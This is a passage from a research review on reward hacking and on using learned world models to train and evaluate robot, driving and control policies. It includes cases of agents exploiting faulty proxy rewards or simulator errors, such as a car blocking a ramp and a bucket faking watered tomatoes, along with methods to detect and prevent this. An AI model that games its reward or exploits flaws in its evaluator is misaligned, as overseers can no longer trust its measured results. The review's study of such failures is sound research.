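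Liu and colleagues instead treat every reward with correlation r to the proxy as a possible true reward, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. They still have to assume a value for r, but they choose it by the policy's worst-case score, so they never use the true reward. They also found that policies trained with the original method visited some situations that never occurred under the reference policy, because the extra network hadn't been trained long enough to recognise them. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem.

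Their policies had broadly similar true rewards to the original method's and better worst-case scores, which is unsurprising because their method optimises the worst case. In another version, the possible true rewards differ only in how they weight a known list of factors. This version lost some of its advantage when the researchers tested it with factors missing from the list. Such an omission can be serious. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy leaves out political cost, which has the same weight as infections in the true reward.

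### Repairing the proxy

A penalty works best with a good reference policy, which a team may not have. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that corrects the proxy itself. The method trains a policy on the current reward, and a judge then compares pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and picks the better run in each pair. From these choices, the method learns a correction to add to the proxy, then repeats the cycle.

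Many different corrections to the reward would fit the judge's answers. If the judge prefers an ordinary merge to a blocked ramp, the method could raise the reward for merging or lower it for blocking. It favours lowering the reward of the rejected run, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too high in some situations. It also avoids changing the reward where the proxy already agreed with the judge. Both biases weaken over time, so the method can still recover if the assumption is wrong.

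On the same four tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. It did so even when the reference policy was an untrained network. However, the judge was a program that applied the true reward with random noise, so the experiments didn't test the method against the systematic mistakes people make. In the diabetes task, training on the repaired reward for longer than the method had done eventually made the policy worse.

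### Forecasting the effect of an update

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop the learner from picking up the hack at all. Their method keeps a value function and a reward model fitted to the rewards received so far. When the learner receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the method runs a check before it stores the experience:

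1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies in the simulator or in a learned world model.
3. It scores both with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the check.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well.

In one task, the agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down. The objective is to move the box up, which earns 1 point, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. An ordinary learner keeps pressing the cell, which moves the box the wrong way. With the check, the copy that trained on the 5 points goes to the bottom and moves the box down. The current reward model has only learned that moving the box up is good, so this copy scores lower and the method discards the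 experience.

The copies need enough training for their behaviour to change. Comparing the policy before and after a single update failed, because by the time one update changed the behaviour, the reward model and value function had already learned to favour the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. The robots could earn false bonuses, for example by holding an arm in a particular spot or by running in a way that caused sensor errors. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while learners with the check performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. Training the robots with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

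A simpler method achieved much of the same success. The researchers also froze the reward model after its initial training and let the policy learn from its predictions without checks. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where a punishment applies only when a supervisor is present, because the policy exploited the frozen model's errors. Checks therefore help mainly when the initial reward model is inaccurate.

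Both methods depend on initial data without hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers made versions with the loophole removed, which requires knowing where the loophole is. For the robots, random movement provided suitable data because it almost never triggered the bonuses. Without initial training, the learner in the box task hacked the reward just as an ordinary learner would.

The method can also use a learned world model for its forecasts. In the box task, a model trained on 50 episodes of random play worked as well as the real simulator. The model can be inexact, but it has to rank the two copies correctly. This can fail in a version of the tomato task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The check worked there only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. A model trained on what the robot saw would presumably have predicted success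 under the bucket.

The check also probably wouldn't have caught the car on the ramp. The bonuses in these tasks are surprising, but the traffic proxy rewards average speed from the beginning. A reward model trained on ordinary traffic would learn to score speed highly, so it would give blocking the ramp a high score. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts instead of following the track.

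### The true reward is also a formula

The two main sets of experiments define the diabetes policy's goal differently. Pan and colleagues treat the expected cost to the patient as the true reward and health risk as the faulty proxy. They have in mind a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator but makes health risk the true reward and cost the proxy. A policy that gives more insulin to lower the risk is therefore a failure in Pan and colleagues' experiments and a success in those of *Correlated Proxies*. Pan and colleagues' cost formula uses $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one avoided visit is worth about 4,200 units. The formula leaves out what the patient would pay to avoid the emergency itself.

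The pandemic task raises a similar question. Policies with larger networks tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking because strict rules could cause unrest while few people are visibly ill, but some public health officials would probably consider it good policy.

*Correlated Proxies* also includes a chatbot task where the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a much larger one. The researchers didn't train a policy on the larger model for comparison because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough training.

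## Do simulated scores predict real scores?

Several teams have tested whether simulated scores can replace some real-world trials. They score a set of finished policies in both a world model and reality. If the scores agree well, engineers can use the model to choose which policies to test in the real world.

### Measures of agreement

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line and equals 1 when they follow a rising line exactly. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) added a third measure in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures the size of ranking mistakes. When the model puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores.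 The MMRV is the average of every policy's largest violation, so 0 is perfect.

Here are four invented policies and two invented world models:

| | Real success | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Policy B | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy C | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Policy D | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
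| MMRV | – | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Real success lost by choosing the model's top policy | – | 15 points | 0 |

Model X ranks the two best policies in the wrong order, and Model Y does the same with the two worst. X looks better on two of the three measures and equal on the third, but a team relying on it would deploy the wrong policy. Its correlation is high because the weak policies score so far below the strong ones that a line fits well even with the top two reversed. A team that wants to pick one policy should therefore also look at the last row, which few studies report.

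Li and colleagues point out that when all the policies are about equally good, a little noise in the real trials can change the Pearson correlation drastically. They also point out that Spearman's correlation penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping the best and the worst. All three measures also miss some large errors. A model that halved every success rate would score perfectly on all three, though it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often the robot fails.

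### Robot arms in a hand-built simulator

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies that had learned from recordings of real robots. They aimed only to approximate the real laboratories. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects and the arm, and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements. The comparison covered two types of robot and about 1,500 episodes in total.

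For one of the robots, six policies attempted three kinds of task: picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.92 and the MMRV was 0.056. Checking how closely a policy's actions match recordings left out of its training takes less work, but its correlation with real success averaged only 0.31 and its MMRV was 0.375.

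This is a good result, but the choice of policies made it easier to get. Three of the six were the same policy at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Telling an untrained policy from a finished one doesn't take a very good simulator, so 0.92 probably overstates how well SIMPLER would separate two strong policies.

The scene's appearance affected how well simulated scores matched real ones, and correcting only part of it could make the match worse. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual corrections, 0.050 with all of them, and 0.142 when the researchers corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the uncorrected arm but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected arms. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive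 to the change than a rival policy. Changing the can's mass or the friction shifted success rates by up to 15%, but simulated and real scores still agreed strongly.

### Robot arms in video world models

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (later renamed WorldGym), replaced the hand-built simulator with a video model trained on recordings from several robots. GPT-4o judged whether each generated video showed a success. For the scores below, another simulator, LIBERO, stood in for reality. They ran a policy called OpenVLA in it, both unmodified and with random noise added to its actions.

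| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Original | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Original | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Original | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| A little noise | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| More noise | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Most noise | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the original policy, whose runs were part of its training data, and overrated the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it still preserves rankings. It does among the original policy's four groups of tasks and among the three noisy policies, but not between the original policy and the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. One noisy policy nearly always fails in LIBERO but succeeds 50% of the time in the world model. That 50% has a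 standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the 58-point gap between the two policies in LIBERO is large enough that it should have been clear in the world model too.

The false successes probably come from the dynamics, not the judge. In a separate check on genuine videos, GPT-4o passed none of the failed LIBERO attempts and 3% of the failed real-robot attempts, though generated videos may fool it more easily. The video model followed the arm's movements well but had more trouble with contact. In one clip an orange disappeared, and in another an object changed into something else. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the recordings contain far fewer frames of contact than of the arm moving freely.

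Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison with physical robots. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the company's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were misspelled or in another language. Including later tests, the study used more than 1,600 real trials. People judged the eight-second generated videos. The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions accurately and rose with the real rates, but were consistently too low.

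If each version had one real trial per combination, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The study is therefore strong evidence that Veo can tell good policies from mediocre ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank two good ones correctly.

The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the new objects most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but these figures are based on only four points. Policies were hardest to compare on new objects because they all did badly. The videos helped to explain why. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, one policy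 reached for a familiar banana. Veo also had trouble simulating contact, and in one video an extra object appeared while the gripper was touching something else.

Veo's scores were too low even in unfamiliar scenes, but Quevedo and colleagues' model scored noisy policies far too high. This may be because Veo's test changed the scenes but not how the robot moved, while the noise produced movements unlike those in the recordings. If so, the second result is more worrying for reinforcement learning, which also produces unfamiliar movements.

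A model can also help find dangers that would be risky to look for on a real robot. In Veo's videos, one policy touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The policy did the same on a real robot when researchers staged the scenes with props. These tests confirmed the dangers Veo showed, but they didn't measure how many others it missed.

### Driving scores compared with other simulators

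The NAVSIM driving score comes from a four-second plan in recorded traffic, so its designers checked whether it reflects performance on longer drives. They scored 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes and compared the results with those from the nuPlan simulator, in which the car revises its plan ten times a second for 15 seconds. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score agreed better with nuPlan's than did an older measure based mainly on distance from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* warns that a high score in one doesn't guarantee a high score in the other, since small errors can build up over a longer drive.

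The comparison didn't involve any driving on real roads. NAVSIM's formula is also a faster version of nuPlan's, so the agreement can't confirm that the formula rewards the right things.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM with a less closely related benchmark, Bench2Drive, in which planners drive short routes among cars that react to them. Across the eight planners they found with published scores on both, the Spearman correlation was 0.90, but the top two planners swapped places, as in the invented example. DriveSuprim led SparseDriveV2 93.5 to 92.0 in NAVSIM but trailed it 83.0 to 89.2 in Bench2Drive. The MMRV across all eight planners is about 0.05, which would count as excellent in the robot studies.

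Another planner, SafeDrive, fell from third to fifth. It had the best safety scores in NAVSIM, but it drives cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalizes driving too slowly. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the benchmarks score slow driving rather than how they predict traffic. More accurate simulation wouldn't settle which ranking of SafeDrive is right.

### A planner that outscores recorded drivers

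In September 2026 a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi reported DriveRL, a planner that scores above recorded human drivers on nuPlan (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *DriveZero*). DriveRL starts from random behaviour and learns by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes built from about 920,000 moments of recorded driving. It receives the positions of cars, lanes and traffic lights directly. A second planner, DriveZero, receives only camera images and learns by imitating DriveRL's paths.

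The other cars repeat their recorded movements in some nuPlan tests and follow a simple rule-based model of a driver in the rest. The human score comes from replaying the path the person drove.

| Test set | Human, recorded traffic | DriveRL, recorded traffic | Human, reacting traffic | DriveRL, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
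| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

DriveRL leads the replayed driver by 14 to 20 points in reacting traffic, but this lead is a poor measure of skill because the other cars no longer move as they did in the recording and the replayed driver can't brake for them. The tests in recorded traffic are fairer, and DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points in those. Published scores for a single planner can differ by a similar amount. On Val14 with reacting traffic, *DriveZero* lists the CaRL planner at 93.1, while *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a rival planner, lists it at 90.6.

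DriveRL also trained under conditions similar to the test's. Half of its training scenes used recorded traffic and half used rule-based drivers like those in the test, and its reward covers safety, rule-following and comfort, much like the nuPlan score. For use on real roads, the Xiaomi team trains DriveRL with copies of itself driving some of the other cars, because rule-based traffic doesn't respond as people do. The team considers this change important for real driving, but it brought little benefit on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the benchmark's own rule-based traffic.

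The NAVSIM results show where such a lead can come from. The best version of the camera planner scores 95.3 and the human drivers 94.8. The human drivers lose points almost only on progress, where they score 87.5 and the planner 92.5. That difference is worth about two points in the total, enough to outweigh the planner's faults. Those faults include causing a collision in at least one scene in 125, while the human drivers caused none. Few passengers would accept that risk for faster progress, though the comparison is a little unfair to the planner, because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human path scored badly and the recorded cars can't avoid a collision.

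NAVSIM also measures progress against a rule-based planner's estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. In some scenes, the human driver waits on a road that looks clear while the camera planner drives on. The driver may have been needlessly slow, or may have noticed something missing from the recording's labels, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, but NAVSIM scores both cases the same way.

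So DriveRL and its student score higher on these formulas than people who weren't trying to maximise them. That is an achievement for a planner that never copied a human path, and it shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond the recordings it learns from. We would need accident and intervention rates from real roads to tell whether the planners drive better than people. Xiaomi has put DriveRL on a small fleet but doesn't report these rates.

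### From realistic video to useful training

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that researchers often claim more for a world model than their tests can support. They rank the tests by the strength of the evidence each provides that a model is useful for decisions.

| Level | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? |
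| 1. Prediction of recordings | Does it match what happened next in a recording held back from training? |
| 2. Meaning | Does it show the requested task and objects? |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Do objects stay solid, fall and collide as they should? |
| 4. Response to actions | Does a different action lead to the correct different result? |
| 5. Outcomes | Does the model predict success, reward or value correctly? |
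| 6. Policy ranking | Do policies score in the same order as in reality? |
| 7. Usefulness for decisions | Does planning or training in the model improve real results? |

The order is only approximate. Some models help a robot plan without generating any images, so they can do well at level 7 but produce nothing to evaluate at level 0. The step to level 4 is probably the most important, because a model can pass every test below that level while ignoring the robot's actions.

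Researchers disagree about how well results at the lower levels predict results at the higher ones. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark, WorldArena, on which the models with the best-looking videos weren't the most useful. By contrast, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) used 324,000 hand-labelled rollouts to test which automatic measures identify the models that evaluate robot policies well. Measures of visual fidelity did best, with an average correlation of 0.78. Both findings can be true, because a measure with a correlation of 0.78 is good enough to discard bad models but could still rank many good ones in the wrong order. *GigaWorld-1* itself recommends judging models on long rollouts and unfamiliar situations instead of the quality of short videos.

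Level 7, the real performance of an agent trained in the model, is the most direct test but the hardest to interpret. Yang calls it the "gold standard" but notes that it gives little insight into what went wrong. A trained robot could fail because of the model, the reward or the learning algorithm, so Yu and colleagues recommend reporting levels 4 to 6 as well.

### Policies that never trained in the model

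All the robot studies above stop at level 6. None of their policies had trained in the model that scored them, so they could not have learned to exploit it. A correlation measured before such training may not hold afterward, as in the experiments with faulty rewards.

Suppose a team uses Model X from the first example to train a fifth policy, which succeeds 95% of the time in the model and 40% in reality. Over all five policies, the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.70. The policy that scores highest in the model is now 40 points below the best policy in real success, instead of 15. The team could not have predicted this from the scores of the first four policies.

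Yu and colleagues propose measuring this directly with the *exploitability gap*, the difference between a model's predicted value and the real value for policies optimised in that model. For the fifth policy, the gap is 55 points. Of the roughly forty works they surveyed on training, testing or generating data with world models, about a dozen reported how well the model ranks fixed policies, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The count covers the main measures in each work and may miss some results in appendices. The omission is still surprising, because any team that trains a policy in a model and then runs it on a real robot already has most of what it needs to calculate the gap.

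## Trials on robots, vehicles and other machines

To measure an exploitability gap, a team has to train a policy in the model and then run it on a real machine. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with robot arms. According to Hou and colleagues, robotics researchers first used learned models to compare candidate actions and now increasingly train policies inside them.

In most of these trials, engineers train a policy to imitate human demonstrations, then train a copy of it further by reinforcement learning in the world model. Both policies attempt the same tasks on the same hardware, and the difference in their success rates measures the effect of the further training. Almost any further training might help, so a careful trial also tests a policy given a similar amount of another kind of training.

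Robot trials are slow, so teams typically run only 20 to 50 per task. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 trials and 14 with 50. A 10-point lead on one task could easily be due to chance, but a 40-point lead is unlikely to be.

### Robot arms trained in generated video

*World-Gymnast* started with a policy trained to imitate recordings of a small robot arm called WidowX. The policy then trained on 17 tabletop tasks in the video model, with GPT-4o's pass or fail as the reward. This took one to two days on four graphics processors. The researchers tested the trained policy on four tasks that were not in World-Gymnast's training set. They used AutoEval, a station with two real WidowX arms that is open to other teams and uses a separate policy to reset the scene between trials. They ran ten trials per task and repeated this five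 times.

The table gives success rates on the real arms, with standard errors.

| Task | Imitation alone | Imitation plus successes from the model | Training in a hand-built simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
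| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

World-Gymnast succeeded 67.5% of the time on average across the four tasks, compared with 45% for the policy trained in the hand-built simulator and 28.5% for imitation alone. On three tasks, World-Gymnast's lead over the simulator-trained policy is about three standard errors or more. On the fourth, closing the drawer, the simulator-trained policy led by 12 points, but that is only about 1.5 standard errors and may be due to chance. World-Gymnast did no better than imitation on that task.

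These standard errors come from repeated trials of a trained policy, so the table can't show how much performance would vary between training runs. A second run with the same settings might produce a noticeably better or worse policy.

The third column tests whether the model's videos help without reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the starting policy in the video model for as many steps as World-Gymnast had, kept the attempts that a judge marked as successful, and trained the policy to imitate them along with the original recordings. This barely helped. *World-Gymnast* suggests that impossible physics and wrong verdicts harm this kind of imitation more than they harm reinforcement learning. Imitation may also help less because it learns only from successes, whereas reinforcement learning also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely. The 17% in the last row is especially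 unreliable. Fifty trials can't produce that figure, but three groups of ten would give 17 ± 17% if all five successes fell in one group.

### What differed between the two simulators

The hand-built simulator was SIMPLER. In earlier tests of finished policies, its scores had agreed well with real-world scores. The comparison here changed three things at once.

The first was the world in which the policy practised, and the second was the list of tasks. The SIMPLER policy trained on seven tasks, including digital copies of all four test set-ups, which should have given it an advantage.

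The third was the reward. World-Gymnast's policy received 1 or 0 for a whole attempt, while the SIMPLER policy received 1 for success and 0.1 for each of five signs of progress, added up over the steps. If the robot can collect this partial credit at every step, holding the eggplant in the air for three steps earns up to 1.5, more than the 1 for success, so a policy could exploit the reward by never letting go. It isn't clear whether this happened. The signs of progress also fit drawers badly, since a robot doesn't lift a drawer, and that may be why training in SIMPLER didn't improve drawer opening.

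In the trial, training with a video model and a pass-or-fail judge worked better than training with a hand-built simulator and partial credit. Because both the simulator and the reward differed, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from more realistic predictions and how much from the simpler reward.

### Further results from World-Gymnast

The researchers also expanded the training material with scenes in which an image editor had inserted extra objects, new instructions for existing scenes, and five more tasks. The success rate on the training tasks, using starting images held back from training, rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%. They measured these gains only in the video model, with an image-and-text model judging success. A policy that had learned to exploit either model would also score higher on this test, so the figures are a poor guide to performance on the real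 arms.

Two other experiments did use the real arms. In one, the policy trained further in the model, starting from the first camera image of the test scene. Its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally got worse. In the other, the video model was updated with real attempts, and a policy then trained in it closed the drawer 95% of the time. Since the first method did at least as well without any robot data, the experiments don't show that the update was needed.

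*World-Gymnast* describes two weaknesses besides the risk that a policy exploits false physics. The video model can't start from scenes very different from its recordings, and the judge sometimes reports successes or failures that didn't happen. The paper doesn't report how often each problem occurred. The real arm failed to put the eggplant in the sink in 28% of trials, and the cause could have been the video model, the judge or too little training.

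### Scoring a few seconds at a time

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for prediction and evaluation. The first predicts what a two-armed robot's three cameras will show over the next 25 frames, or about 1.7 seconds. The second, the value model, estimates from an image how well the task is going.

The value model learned from two kinds of target. One was the fraction of the recording that had passed, which gives a smooth estimate of progress but hardly changes when mistakes occur. The other was based on how attempts ended, with +1 for success and −1 for failure, passed back to earlier moments by bootstrapping. In one example, the estimate rises as the arm picks up a blue brick and drops when the arm moves towards the yellow box.

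The method scores a planned movement by averaging the values of the predicted frames and subtracting the value of the current frame. If the current frame has a value of 0.40 and the predicted frames average 0.46, the movement gets an advantage of 0.06. The method sorts advantages into ten levels and trains the policy to produce the movements that go with each level. On the real robot, engineers set the policy to produce movements at the top level.

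RISE makes at most two predictions in a row from any recorded scene, so it never needs to generate a whole attempt. Like Dreamer 3's short rollouts, this limits dynamics error but makes training depend heavily on the value model.

The three tasks were sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it, and closing a box with a cup inside. Each policy had 20 trials per task.

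| Task | Imitation | Imitation with human corrections | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick sorting | 35% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Backpack packing | 30% | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| Box closing | 35% | 40% | 60% | 95% |

RECAP also teaches a policy which movements go with a high advantage, but it uses only recorded attempts and no world model. Yang and colleagues highlight gains of 35, 45 and 35 points over RECAP. For the backpack, imitation with human corrections did better than RECAP, so RISE's lead over the best alternative was 35 points rather than 45. A success rate of 85% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. The combined results for the three tasks are more convincing, with RISE succeeding in 53 of 60 trials and RECAP in 30.

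The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the brick task on the real robot. The complete system scored 70% in these trials, below the 85% it scored in the main comparison.

| Version | Placed in the right box | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 92% | 70% |
| Value model without success and failure targets | 72% | 35% |
| Value model without progress targets | 87% | 50% |
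| Prediction model without training on other robots' data | 60% | 15% |

Trials on machines rarely separate errors in evaluation from errors in prediction this clearly. After the first change, which affected only the evaluation, the robot still picked up and placed bricks as reliably as before but put more of them in the wrong box. A smooth progress estimate would miss this kind of mistake. The last change, which affected only the predictions, hurt performance even more.

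Real recordings also had to stay in the training data. In an earlier series of tests, the policy completed the brick task in 50% of trials when recordings made up 60% of the data, but in only 5% when they made up 10%. When they made up 90%, it succeeded in 30% of trials, probably because it could then learn little from the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best share takes trial and error, and that the model can still predict physically impossible events in rare situations.

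### Successes that happen only in the model

Two other methods generate complete attempts, so they can reward the result itself. However, the world model may show a success where the real robot would fail.

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the recordings. Human demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a model trained on them has few examples of a gripper missing. The researchers ran the imitation policy on the robot, recorded 128 attempts, including failures, and trained the model further on these. They also used these new recordings to train a small network to recognise success. It checks clips of eight frames and passes an attempt if any clip looks like a success. This gives a long attempt many chances of a false pass, but in tests the network's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed successes and false passes and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.95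 on every task.

WMPO's only real-robot task was fitting a square onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. In 30 trials each, imitation succeeded 53% of the time, a method that learned directly from the recorded attempts 60%, and WMPO 70%. WMPO's lead over imitation is five trials, which could easily be chance.

The team's experiments in a physics simulator give firmer evidence, with four tasks and 128 starting positions for each. The average success rate rose from 34% to 47% with 128 recorded attempts and to 58% with 1,280. The method without a world model reached 37% and 42%, respectively. When the square hit the stick in simulation, the imitation policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the WMPO policy lifted the square, realigned it and tried again. The demonstrations contained no collisions, so the WMPO policy can't have copied this response from people.

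Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, treat invented successes as the central problem of such training. In one of their examples, the model shows the gripper holding an object that the real gripper missed. They combine three remedies:

- The model always receives the first frame of the attempt along with the most recent ones. Without the first frame, the scene gradually drifts and objects disappear.
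- Some rollouts start from a recorded moment shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the model has less to predict before the critical contact.
- After a first round of training, the improved policy makes new attempts outside the model, and the researchers train the model further on them.

The team tested the third remedy using the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world. During the first round of training, the policy's success in the model kept rising while its success in LIBERO lagged behind, so the exploitability gap grew. The gap narrowed after the researchers updated the model.

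Adding attempts by the improved policy also helped more than adding attempts by the starting policy. A model trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy produced policies that succeeded 75.8% of the time on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the starting policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The starting policy succeeded 50% of the time, so most of the improvement was possible even with the uncorrected model.

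Jiang and colleagues then used two real arms, with three tasks each and 30 trials per task. They ran WMPO for comparison.

| Arm | Imitation | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51% | 64% | 80% |
| AgileX Piper | 16% | 19% | 29% |

More than half of the gain on the first arm came from picking up a banana, where successes rose from 11 to 26 out of 30. The second arm is less precise, and gains there were smaller. Successes at folding a towel, for example, rose from 3 to 6. When the team started from a stronger imitation policy on that arm, average success rose from 34% to 57%. How well the method works therefore seems to depend on both the hardware and the starting policy.

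### Balloons and fusion machines

Policies trained in hand-built simulators were used outside the laboratory earlier. In 2020 Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported a controller for the balloons of Loon, a Google project to provide internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind that blows the right way. The reward depended mainly on a balloon's distance from a target point and was highest within 50 km of it.

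Loon's reinforcement learning controller flew real balloons over the Pacific and outperformed the company's previous controller. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the balloons stayed within the 50 km region about 55% of the time on average, over flights lasting days and sometimes weeks. It also cites simulations in which success varied greatly with season and region. Percentages from different campaigns therefore can't be compared, and judging a controller requires flying another one in similar winds.

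Loon closed in 2021, but researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to cheaper latex balloons and to avoiding no-fly zones. Others have returned to planning each action when it is needed, as in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025).

The second well-known case is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for fusion power research that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so a controller has to adjust the magnetic coils continually. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a network in a simulator to set the coil voltages directly from magnetic sensor readings. The reward measured how close the plasma's current, position and shape were to their targets. On a real tokamak in Lausanne, the network held several plasma shapes, including two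 separate plasmas at once.

Other laboratories followed. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work since 2024 on the fusion machines DIII-D in San Diego and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), controllers trained in a simulator worked on the real DIII-D in high-performance plasmas and during sudden changes in the plasma's state.

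Comparisons with conventional controllers have often been made only in simulation, though. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that, in a simulator, a learned controller tracked its target about as accurately as the usual one while driving the coils less hard. The learned controller then ran on the machine. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) also compares its controller with DIII-D's existing one in a simulator before testing it on the machine, but the simulator is different from the one used for training. This is a useful precaution because a controller that had learned to exploit errors in the training simulator would lose that advantage in the second one, unless both had the same errors.

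Fusion machines and balloons suit this kind of training. Physicists can describe much of how a plasma responds to a magnetic field with equations, and decades of weather records describe the winds. Instruments can also measure success as a number, which leaves less room for evaluation error than in driving.

### Road vehicles

The most detailed road trial comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, a project by the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese company Huawei and others. It aims at dangerous situations that are too rare in recordings for a policy to learn from. The method has four steps:

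1. A policy learns to imitate human driving, then drives through recorded scenes in a simple simulator. The team keeps the scenes in which it crashes or leaves the road.
2. Software rebuilds each of these scenes in three dimensions, so that the car's cameras can view it from new positions.
3. A learned model of traffic generates variations, for example by making another driver cut in more sharply. One scene can yield hundreds.
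4. The policy trains in these variations with a reward for safety, comfort and progress.

The world model combines a reconstruction, which supplies what the cameras see, with a learned traffic model, which predicts what other drivers do. The traffic model is harder to check because the team deliberately steers it towards near-collisions that may never have happened. A car trained mainly on such scenes could become timid in ordinary traffic. To prevent this, *World Engine* mixes in ordinary recordings and penalises the policy for moving far from the version trained by imitation, much as Dreamer 4 does. *World Engine* reports that performance in common situations stayed strong.

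In public test scenes, the policy had to drive for four seconds without hitting anything or leaving the road. The developers estimate that their method gave the same benefit as 14 times more recorded driving. They partly extrapolated that figure, because adding recordings had almost stopped improving the policy.

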